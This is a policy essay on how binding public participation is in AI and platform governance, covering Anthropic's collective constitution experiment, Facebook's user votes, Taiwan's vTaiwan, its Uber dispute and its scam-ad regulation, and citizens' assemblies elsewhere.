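Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written statement of how they should behave. In the original method, a model compared two responses and chose the one that better fitted a principle from the constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried to write a set of these principles with the public.

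For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used a modified version of Polis to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers screened out people who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because participants in an unscreened pilot had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Claudia Chwalisz criticised this kind of filter.

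The organisers then made many decisions of their own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same experiment, lists them openly. The Collective Intelligence Project was the only moderator and kept 275 statements, about a quarter. Most of its criteria were routine, such as excluding duplicates and nonsense, but it also removed statements that were technically infeasible or concerned a product's capabilities rather than its values. One removed statement would have denied AI to people with a criminal record.

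Researchers ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723. The score multiplies the agreement rates of the two opinion groups Polis had found, so a statement that was equally popular in both needed about 85% agreement in each.

A threshold like this selects principles that hardly anyone opposes. The groups split over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and over whether it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so neither statement met it. Nobody asked the public to settle these disputes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to weigh conflicting principles for itself.

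To test the effect of the public's principles, the researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared about half their concepts, but the public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on adapting to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%).

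Landemore takes the result as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. It is some evidence, but Anthropic itself called the difference in bias small, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. Huang and colleagues also had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. Any public process that controls only the text is limited in what it could achieve, because a company might adopt every word and still fail to train a model that behaves accordingly.

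The experiment also showed how much the public depends on the developer. Participants who disliked the result could not have trained a better model themselves. Anthropic reported that the training was harder than expected, and its researchers doubted they could have managed it without close help from the method's inventors.

### What Anthropic did with the result

The model trained on the public constitution was only for research. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Ovadya and colleagues place the experiment at L1. They write that to reach L2, Anthropic would have had to set in advance how it would merge, translate and accept or reject the public's statements. A binding commitment to adopt the outcome could have raised the experiment to L3.

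In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic calls it "the final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. The company asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. Landemore points out that the tens of millions of people who use the model had no part in writing it. An article in Lawfare left open whether outside examiners would ever have meaningful authority to amend the text.

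In March 2026, Anthropic published an interview study of nearly 81,000 Claude users, about eighty times as many people as it consulted in 2023. According to its *Societal Impacts* research page, the company uses such findings to change Claude's behaviour and its products. But the interviewer, an AI system, asked participants about their uses, hopes and fears, and did not ask them to write rules. The level of binding force therefore stayed at L1, or may have fallen, despite the much larger number of participants.

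### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI and Meta have tried other designs, with similar results.

| Consultation | Participants | Subject | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Methods for gathering public input | L0 or L1 |
| OpenAI, collective alignment survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people | How its models should behave by default | L1 |
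| Meta, Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in virtual reality | L1 |
| Meta, two Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each | Generative AI, including transparency and data retention | L1 |

OpenAI's grants are hard to rank by binding force because they paid for prototypes. A team could build an excellent way of consulting the public without OpenAI ever using it for a decision. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

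The later survey had a clearer connection to OpenAI's products. The company compared people's views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. OpenAI chose which changes to accept, so this was still L1. But an L1 process can have effects when the company gives up little by making the changes, as the inequality would predict.

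Meta's forums involved more deliberation. Participants discussed the questions in small online groups, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run the first forum. Landemore regards the forums as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, and wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution. That would make them more regular, but they would remain advisory unless Meta also gave up its veto.

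These consultations covered chatbot behaviour, the treatment of users and consultation methods. No company used them to ask whether it should carry out a training run, how much compute it should buy or what it may do with a model before release. The companies have kept decisions about the largest uses of compute at L0.

### Facebook's user votes

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let users vote on changes to the site's governing policies. A proposal went to a vote automatically if it attracted more than 7,000 comments, and the result bound the company if at least 30% of active users took part. Below that turnout, the vote was advisory. On paper, the system resembled L4.

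Facebook's user votes never bound the company in practice. By the last vote, in December 2012, Facebook had about a billion users, and a binding result needed around 300 million voters. Fewer than 700,000 people took part, less than 0.1% of users. A large majority of them opposed the proposed changes, which included abolishing the votes. Facebook went ahead anyway, as its rules allowed. Frazier blames the scheme's failure on low turnout.

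Facebook had grounds for using a threshold to keep 0.1% of its users from deciding its policies, since the people who vote on such things are unlikely to resemble its users as a whole. But the rule treated everyone who didn't vote as having left the decision to the company. Even a unanimous vote by 299 million people would have been advisory.

Facebook could have avoided this problem by choosing a group of users by lottery and binding itself to their verdict. A random sample of 1,000 users can estimate the opinion of a billion to within about three percentage points, and its members have time to hear evidence. Instead, Facebook's rule made a vote binding only if 300 million people took part. The chance of that was close to zero, and so was the effect on the company's behaviour.

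Anyone assessing a promise to obey the public should therefore check how likely its conditions are to be met. Facebook also kept the power to change the system itself, which only an L5 arrangement would have taken away. If the votes had become burdensome, the company could have proposed ending them, and a low turnout would have been enough for the proposal to pass.

### What makes a commitment hard to revoke

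A company's commitment is more credible when the company cannot release itself from it. Someone else must have the right to refuse changes to the commitment, know when it is breached, and be able to act on the breach. A promise in a blog post meets none of these conditions, but a company can write some commitments into its legal structure.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty leaves directors a great deal of room for judgement. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so the people the company affects have no right to go to court.

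Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more unusual constraint. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust for the company, describes a group of experts with the power, over time, to elect most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that four of the five seats were filled in October, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The Trust's single share has no expiry date.

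How firmly the Trust binds Anthropic depends on who can override it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to a "failsafe" by which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the Trust's own agreement. That agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders could not check how large a majority was required.

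The share offering moves much of this power to the founders. One special share will give Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many shares the company issues. They will lose this majority only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds the share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust will protect Anthropic's mission better from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

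The Trust also gives the public no vote. The trustees choose their own successors, and no citizens' assembly or user ballot has a say in the choice. Anthropic's decisions would be at L0 for the public even if the Trust controlled all of them. Directors the Trust elected could commit the company to a binding public process, but a later board might withdraw the commitment.

A company's limits on itself are weakest where they would most harm its business. In its filing, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but makes other steps to slow development depend on the rest of the industry. No arrangement of Anthropic's shares can remove the competitive disadvantage of slowing down alone.

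*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, raises a different objection. It credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other big AI company has, but argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should be decided by legislatures, treaties and the public, and should not depend on a chief executive's moral courage. On this view, even a perfectly reliable promise from a company would leave the decision with the wrong people.

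OpenAI's commitments are backed by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. Because a non-profit controlled the company, they could have challenged its plan to restructure. In October 2025 they let the plan go ahead on conditions. The non-profit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to halt model releases. On safety and security, the directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

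OpenAI cannot drop these conditions on its own, but it can ask the attorneys general for new ones. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if the company did so because its structure was making it hard to sell shares at a good price. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, which gives the public an indirect say. An assembly that wanted OpenAI to delay a model would still have to persuade the safety committee, because the conditions do not require the committee to listen to an assembly.

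### Frazier's council

Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, whose standards companies would have a financial reason to meet. Its members would be 100 Americans, chosen by lot to represent the country, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions for AI models, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them.

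The Council would choose from existing drafts instead of writing its own. AI companies and research organisations could submit drafts, and so could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would analyse the drafts for missing elements and undue risks. It could also reconvene the Council if more capable models made a constitution inadequate. Each new Council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

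This would be L4 for the government's own purchasing, because the Council would meet on a fixed schedule and its choice would bind federal buyers. It would drop to L2 if officials could keep out any draft they disliked by calling it too risky. It would not reach L5, because the members could not change the Council's powers or how it worked.

A developer could ignore the Council's decisions and train its models as it pleased, but it would have to give up federal work. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks that large firms and other customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. The proposal would therefore impose a penalty for refusing that the company does not control, which none of the companies' own consultations did.

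The choice of three constitutions could make that cost easy to avoid. A developer could submit its own constitution and, if the Council selected it, qualify for contracts without changing anything. Even a demanding constitution would govern only how certain models behave. The developer could sell those models to the government and still decide for itself the size of its next training run and how to use the resulting model internally.

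## Government promises to respond: Taiwan and the citizens' assemblies

Frazier's council would depend on a government to penalise companies that ignored it. Governments that consult the public usually promise much less. Many accept only a response duty, which obliges them to reply publicly to the recommendations but not to adopt any. Others promise to adopt whatever the participants agree on, or at least to put it before parliament or the voters.

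The company that a recommendation concerns is not a party to either promise. The recommendation can change what the company does only if the government decides to act and the company decides to comply. A duty to respond affects only the government's decision. In the inequality C < pS + R, it raises R for ministers, who look bad if they refuse without giving a reason. The company's calculation stays the same until the government threatens a penalty.

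A government that only has to respond to recommendations can reject one just by saying it would cost too much. But ministers have to give that reason in public, and opponents can attack a bad reason more easily than silence. Taiwan is a useful test of how much this matters, because its government has consulted the public about Uber and about large online platforms such as Meta's.

### How vTaiwan worked

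In 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days over a trade deal with China. That December a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked a community of volunteer programmers called g0v to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. In return she offered "binding consultation". The volunteers, Audrey Tang among them, built vTaiwan.

The 2016 article *vTaiwan* describes four stages. Participants voted on statements in Polis, scholars and officials answered the main points in a broadcast meeting, and the parties most affected met in person. The government then either bound itself to the points of consensus or explained why each was not yet feasible. Ministries also had to answer questions within seven days.

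A government could keep its promise by rejecting every point and giving reasons, so the offer was weaker than the word "binding" suggests. It falls between L1 and L2 on the Democracy Levels scale.

Taiwan's process still produced results. A consultation on the rules for closely held companies began in February 2015 with about 200 suggestions and 20 people in the room, and the agreed position was law by 1 May. But no powerful company stood to lose from that law, and the government badly needed goodwill because the president's approval rating was barely above single digits and legislators remembered the occupation. The protesters had supplied much of the countervailing power that made officials listen.

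### Uber from 2013 to 2019

Uber was a harder case. It entered Taiwan in 2013 with little regard for existing rules, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price*. Tang says drivers for UberX, its cheaper service, had no professional licences, did not insure their passengers and paid no tax on their fares. Taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry to demand a ban, while three ministries disagreed about which of them should handle it.

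vTaiwan took up the question in the summer of 2015. About 3,000 people took part in a four-week Polis survey, and their points of agreement set the agenda for a livestreamed meeting on 27 August, as Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports. Uber, taxi associations, scholars and ministries all attended. The organisers asked each of them for promises, and the government pledged to ratify the consensus. This was a stronger commitment than a response duty.

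Uber nevertheless kept operating without the required licences. By December 2016 regulators had fined it NT$66.05 million for 465 violations, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). The average fine was about NT$142,000, close to the legal maximum of NT$150,000. Breaking the law was still cheap, because Uber counted 15 million trips in its first four years in Taiwan and the fines on the company came to less than NT$5 (about 14 US cents) a trip.

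On 16 December the legislature raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million (about $780,000), 167 times the old limit and the highest such fine in the world. It also created rewards for reporting violations. Uber, which had an obvious interest in objecting, called the change "a rushed decision, taken without consultation". The cabinet replied that policymakers had reached a consensus. But the state acted without a process like vTaiwan, even though a new premier had declared less than five months earlier that all substantial national issues should go through one.

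Uber suspended its service on 10 February 2017, eight weeks after the vote. The company blamed the regulatory environment in its farewell notice, *We Look Forward To Serving You Again* (2017), and hoped that "hitting pause" would restart talks with the government. It returned that year under an agreement to work through licensed rental-car companies.

The taxi industry did not accept this arrangement. Uber's cars still offered a service much like a taxi's, often for less money. In February 2019 the transport ministry proposed a rule, known as the "Uber clause", that would let rental cars charge only by the hour or day. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2019) said the rule's unstated purpose was to exclude Uber and protect established taxi fleets. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry's 60-day consultation had left out drivers, rental companies, consumers and the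 platforms.

That October the company announced in *A Path Forward* (2019) that it would join the government's Multi Purpose Taxi scheme, which lets taxis take bookings through an app. The result matched the 2015 consensus on some points but contradicted it on the most important one.

| What participants agreed in 2015 | What happened under the 2019 arrangement |
|---|---|
| Cars booked through an app need not be yellow | Uber's cars did not have to be yellow |
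| App-based services should not undercut taxi meters | Uber's fares became almost identical to taxi fares |
| The app should show the car, driver, estimated fare and rating | Uber kept its existing app |
| Private cars dispatched through a platform should be legal | Drivers needed taxi licences and taxi plates |

By late November 2019, 7,000 to 8,000 of Uber's 12,000 drivers had the taxi certificate they needed, but only 2,000 to 3,000 had plates.

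### What moved Uber

Tang has said that Uber became a taxi company "not because we forced them to" but because of social norms. The dates make this hard to believe. Uber operated illegally for more than seventeen months after the August 2015 meeting and stopped eight weeks after the legislature made operating illegally expensive. The statute best explains both the suspension and Uber's willingness to return on different terms.

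It does not explain why those terms lasted only two years. AmCham Taiwan attributes the 2019 change to pressure from taxi drivers before an election that both main parties expected to be close. Taxi drivers had associations and votes, and had already surrounded a ministry. The 3,000 people who took part in 2015 had no organisation to defend the consensus when a later government dropped part of it.

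The consultation probably had more influence on the details. It gave officials a set of terms on which app-based services could operate, and several of them survived. The ministry also refused taxi drivers who wanted Uber expelled, and the consultation may have made that easier. Nobody can say how different the rules would have been without it, since other governments arrived at similar ones through ordinary lobbying.

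Uber also wanted to stay in Taiwan. Taiwan and Hong Kong were the only East Asian markets where it had a successful business of its own, and its share offering in May 2019 had disappointed investors, so another withdrawal would have looked bad. A company without these reasons to stay could have treated the 2017 suspension as permanent.

### The assembly of March 2024

Tang was digital minister by the time the government consulted the public about large platforms. On 23 March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly, which Tang now describes as being about deepfake scam advertisements. The ads typically used AI to make a celebrity appear to recommend an investment.

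The assembly's official subject was false information more broadly, with scam advertisements as one example. In its report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs lists four topics, all concerning how platforms should use AI to deal with false information and whether the government or the platforms should take the lead.

The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen numbers and received 1,760 valid responses (0.88%). From the respondents, it selected a group that resembled the population in age, gender and region. In total, 447 people met in 44 small groups, read balanced briefing material and questioned experts. Twelve of the groups consisted of people with digital jobs. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, adds that 436 participants completed surveys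 before and after the event. About 88% of them had a university education, so the group resembled the public less closely than its age and gender balance suggests.

Most opinions changed by only a few points.

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
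| Label posts that contain AI-generated content | 88.4% | −4.4 |
| Oblige platforms to disclose their AI algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is the best evidence that the discussion mattered. An ordinary poll would have suggested that the idea was safe and popular. In a national survey the following year, 90.7% of respondents wanted more transparency about platforms' algorithms, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey*. The two surveys asked different questions, but a minister who had read only the national one could easily have overestimated support for a legal duty to disclose.

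The assembly gave no clear answer on who should take the lead. Afterwards, 85.3% said platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86.2% said the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both.

Participants identified the enforcement problem that later decided the outcome. The concerns the ministry recorded included how Taiwan could enforce penalties against foreign companies and whether fines might fail because they were lower than the profits from breaking the rules.

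### What the assembly changed

Tang's accounts of the result differ. In the AI Now Institute interview from early 2026, Tang described an assembly in March, draft laws in May and a finished statute in July, after which "there are just no deepfake ads anymore" on Taiwanese social media. Tang said this was because the people had drawn the red line together.

In the September interview, Tang said more modestly that the assembly had secured "a response path, not pre-commitment to implement", and that it had contributed agenda-setting, scrutiny and legitimacy to a Cabinet bill already under way. Scam advertisements impersonating celebrities fell from about 38,000 to 1,685 a week on the regulated platforms. Tang attributed the fall to the law together with a public reporting website, AI scanning and enforcement by the platforms.

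The earlier history supports the September version. The Ministry of Justice dates the Cabinet's anti-fraud strategy to July 2022. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that regulators met with Meta and Google for almost four hours in March 2023, and that Meta promised to remove scam advertisements within 8 to 24 hours of a government notice. Later that year, Taiwan required platforms to verify the identity of financial advertisers. The digital ministry began scanning for fraudulent advertisements in December 2023.

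The Cabinet approved the new bill on 9 May 2024, 47 days after the assembly. According to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024), platforms that failed to help identify and remove fraud risked heavy fines and suspension of their services. The legislature passed the bill in July with little debate, which the Taipei Times (2024) took as a sign of broad agreement and public anger about fraud.

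Forty-seven days was enough time to adjust a bill but probably not to start one. The assembly's proposals and the law match most closely on the rules for advertisers. Four days after the assembly, in a conversation published on archive.tw (2024), Tang reported that participants wanted digital signatures and more oversight for paid messages. The law requires platforms to verify advertisers and permits digital signatures as one method. But regulators had begun to demand verification the year before. The assembly may have reassured legislators that the public would accept strict rules, although anger about fraud alone could have done that.

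According to the ministry's latest figures, in *United Against Fraud* (2026), impersonation advertisements fell from a peak of 38,139 a week in 2024 to about 670 a week in June 2026, and fraudulent investment advertisements fell from 77,484 to about 388. The counts come from the ministry's own scanner. The reported fall is large, but comparing the worst week with a later average makes it look steeper than comparing two averages would.

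It is also hard to tell how much advertiser verification and AI scanning each contributed. In June 2025 the ministry told the Taipei Times (2025) that AI scanning had reduced fake celebrity advertisements from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000. In Meta's own tests, verifying advertisers produced an immediate drop in scam advertisements of at most 29%, so most of the fall must have had other causes or taken longer to appear.

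The claim that deepfake advertisements had disappeared was wrong. In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta NT$5 million for breaking the rules on disclosing AI-generated or deepfake images of people in advertisements, and another NT$5 million over its handling of fraudulent advertisements, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported web addresses within the 24-hour limit. Opposition legislators quoted in SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」* put losses from all fraud at NT$164.3 billion over two years.

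The strength of the government's promise explains little about the outcomes of the Uber and 2024 cases. The government pledged to ratify the consensus between Uber's critics and customers, but a later government set aside the main point of that consensus. The 2024 participants were promised only a response, but their preferences were broadly in line with a bill that ministers already wanted.

### Promises in France, Ireland and Ostbelgien

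France's citizens' convention on climate shows how a stronger promise can weaken in practice. President Emmanuel Macron said he would send its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 its 150 members, chosen by lot, delivered 149 proposals. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a plan for democratic control of AI, calls these recommendations "binding", but no French law obliged the president or parliament to adopt them.

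Macron rejected three of the French climate convention's proposals within days, including a levy on large dividends. Parliament and ministers then weakened many others. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half hours. Air France had already accepted a similar limit in 2020 as a condition of state aid, so that condition probably constrained the airline more than the convention did. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it handled their proposals.

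The Irish assemblies have a much better reputation, and One Project credits them with breaking decades of deadlock on marriage equality and abortion. For the Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, the government promised to respond to each report in parliament within four months and, if it accepted a recommendation, to say when it expected to hold any referendum. Voters approved same-sex marriage in 2015 with 62% in favour. After a later citizens' assembly recommended liberalising abortion law, 66% voted in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban.

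The government's duty to respond was only part of the process in Ireland. The constitution can be changed only by referendum, so an assembly's proposal to amend it could lead to a legally binding vote. But the assemblies did not control what reached the ballot. The government agreed to hold a vote on lowering the voting age to 16, then dropped the plan. In 2024, after an assembly on gender equality, it put forward two amendments on family and care, worded differently from the assembly's proposals. Voters rejected both by wide margins.

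A 2019 decree made the duty to respond permanent in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium. A council of 24 citizens chooses topics and convenes assemblies chosen by lot. The regional parliament must publicly discuss the assemblies' recommendations with their members, and politicians must give reasons for rejecting any. This prevents the government from consulting only when the answer suits it, which is one of the main objections to the AI companies' consultations. But Ostbelgien has about 80,000 people, and its parliament, which deals with matters such as schools and care for the elderly, has very little power over a global company.

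Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, followed 571 proposals from local participatory processes in Spain to see which ones the authorities adopted. Authorities carried out more of the proposals from well-designed processes, but the proposals' own features mattered most. Authorities were less likely to implement a proposal that was expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely to implement one with wide support in the municipality.

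OpenAI and Anthropic followed the same pattern in their own consultations, adopting changes that required them to give up little. A proposal to restrict frontier compute would be expensive and would contradict the policy of any government that wants a large AI industry. Local government in Spain is very different from national technology policy, but there is no obvious reason to expect ministers to be more willing to act against richer opponents.

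### Why Meta complied

Internal documents that Reuters obtained show how Meta decided whether to obey once Taiwan's government had chosen to act (Interaksyon, *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026).

Meta's staff knew that verifying every advertiser would reduce fraud. They estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. The company chose a "reactive only" approach, accepting universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Meta denies trying to stall or weaken regulation and says verification is only one of several tools.

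After Taiwan's 2023 law on financial advertisements, Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators. In 2024 the regulators told Meta to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan and that leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta verified its advertisers before the deadline.

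The figures in the documents explain why the threat was so effective. Meta earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from advertisements that broke its rules. That was 18% of its business there, which implies total revenue of about $1.9 billion a year. Fines on about 200 advertisements a week would have consumed all of that revenue. In the worst week of 2024, the ministry's scanner found more than 38,000 impersonation advertisements, so fining one in every 190 would have been enough.

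The public helped make detection likely, mostly by means other than deliberation. The ministry's reporting website opened in September 2024 and had received 1,105,170 reports by July 2026. Officials confirmed about half of them as fraud. Eight people had each filed more than 10,000 reports. Each report raised p, the chance that a violation would bring a penalty, so these eight may have put more pressure on Meta than the 447 people in the assembly.

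Meta's conduct in Japan and Hong Kong suggests what it might have done in Taiwan without the threat. Japanese officials judged the company partly by searching its public library of advertisements, so staff worked out which searches officials were likely to make and deleted the scams that came up. A leading legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification. In Hong Kong, staff helped regulators draft a voluntary charter, and a Meta lobbyist wrote afterwards that the final text "does not introduce new commitments". All three governments had made their displeasure clear, but only Taiwan's had threatened a large penalty.

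Taiwan has since used its powers sparingly. The law allows the ministry to restrict a platform's traffic or block it for serious violations, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. But the ministry did not fine Meta until May 2025, after police had complained of an "endless loop" of monitoring and takedown requests, according to Taiwan News. The fines in 2025 totaled about $590,000, or 0.03% of Meta's estimated revenue in Taiwan. The initial threat led to a verification system, but fines this small give Meta little reason to improve it.

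Meta's compliance in Taiwan also did not protect people elsewhere. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same advertisements more often to people in other countries, and the company recovered much of the revenue. In November 2025 a Reuters reporter tested the system with advertisements promising returns of 10% a week. In an account included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, he writes that he could not run them in Taiwan or Singapore because both require verification. The advertisements ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

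### Whether a compute holder needs the market

A government that can shut a company out of its market can threaten the company's revenue there. Whether that threat is enough depends on whether the company can comply only in that country.

Verifying advertisers for Taiwan cost Meta far less than losing the Taiwanese market would have. The same would be true in a country half the size, because the cost shrinks along with the market. Verifying advertisers worldwide could have cost Meta about $9.9 billion in a year, based on its 2024 revenue, counting both the $2 billion cost of verification and the lost revenue. If Taiwan had demanded worldwide verification, Meta could have refused, given up all $1.9 billion of its Taiwanese revenue, and still been better off.

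Many demands about frontier compute are of this worldwide kind. A developer can switch off a feature for users in one country, but delaying a training run delays it everywhere. Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from a country, and the government will certainly exclude it for a year if it refuses a demand. These figures are invented, in millions of dollars, and leave out effects on reputation.

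| Demand | Cost of complying | Loss from exclusion | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images shown to users in that country | 50 | 1,000 | Comply |
| Release a new model there three months late | 250 | 1,000 | Comply |
| Delay a training run by three months | 2,000 | 1,000 | Leave |
| The same delay, demanded by five such countries together | 2,000 | 5,000 | Comply |

A medium-sized country acting alone can therefore influence how a developer treats that country's residents, but probably not what the developer trains. A citizens' assembly there would face the same limit, even if its government had promised to carry out every recommendation.

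A large market has more leverage over a company. AsiaOne's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam advertisements broke the Digital Services Act. The act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. The maximum fine on Meta's 2024 revenue would have been about $9.9 billion, roughly the most the company expected to pay for verification everywhere. A fine based on worldwide revenue can therefore outweigh the cost of a worldwide change, provided that the company cannot afford to leave the market.

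Frontier developers need customers because companies such as Anthropic have to pay for much of their compute with sales revenue. Losing the European market would hurt such a developer far more than losing the Taiwanese market. Governments could also put pressure on Amazon, Google and Meta by threatening their other large businesses, even in countries where their AI models earn little.

Even so, a government would find it harder to threaten to ban a general-purpose model than an advertisement. Few voters would miss scam advertisements, but Uber's suspension affected 16,000 drivers and the users of an app downloaded more than a million times, and the company appealed to both groups when it left. A ban would immediately hurt a country whose hospitals and offices rely on one model, and the developer, knowing this, might doubt that the government would impose the ban. The safeguards Tang recommends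 to buyers, such as a second supplier, would help if institutions adopted them before a dispute began.

It would also be harder for the public to help with enforcement. Anyone in Taiwan could see a fraudulent advertisement and report it, but outsiders cannot see a company's training runs or its internal use of models. A government cannot directly control that work by restricting access to its market, because the company can do it without selling anything there.

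## Participation as a legal condition with the power to refuse

A legislature could regulate that work more directly by forbidding a company to start it without permission. It could also make public participation a condition of permission, so that a company that started the work without it would be breaking the law.

Most institutions treat participation as an activity to carry out and report. An agency that wants a new system holds meetings about it and then reports that they took place, but it could have bought the system without them. When participation is a legal precondition, the agency must put its plan through a review before it may act, and someone else can reject the plan.

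Pandey and Saxena illustrate the difference with two official texts. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was describing its own past conduct when it wrote of its child-welfare tool that "community engagement has been a priority for the County". Oakland's surveillance ordinance instead limits future decisions by the city council, which may approve a technology only after considering a privacy commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs.

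### Reading the official record

Pandey and Saxena read 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, ordinances and minutes. Eight are on Allegheny, seven on Detroit and seven on Oakland. They analyze each document under five headings, which they illustrate with the county's sentence about engagement. That sentence goes on to mention six meetings.

| Category | What the researchers looked for | What they found in the county's sentence |
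|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether residents appear in quotation, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all | Only the county speaks |
| Input language | The words for what people contributed, such as "feedback" or "refusal" | "Priority" and a count of meetings |
| Decision language | How the institution justifies its choice | Nothing here; elsewhere, the tool's accuracy |
| Structural position | Whether residents' views are central or in an appendix | A prominent place, but only for the procedure |
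| Absence markers | What residents said elsewhere that the document leaves out | What anybody said at the meetings |

They call the way such records filter out dissent the "legibility trap".

### Allegheny County

In August 2016 the county began using software that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls its hotline. According to its process evaluation, the county consulted its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists any participants from the families the tool would score.

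Other researchers did speak to affected families, some of whom objected that the tool treated poverty as a sign of danger to children. This objection appears nowhere in the county's documents. The county's outside ethics reviewers found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate predictive instrument. They therefore considered whether poverty predicts maltreatment but not whether the county should hold it against a family.

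Hotline workers had more influence than anyone at the meetings. According to another study that Pandey and Saxena cite, the scores alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the cases selected for investigation. The workers reduced the disparity to 9% because they could depart from the scores.

### Detroit

Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or a council vote. Civil rights groups organised against it, and in September 2020 the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract. One member, James Tate, said that victims of crime wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. Pandey and Saxena argue that this reply treated an objection to the whole system as just one preference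 among several.

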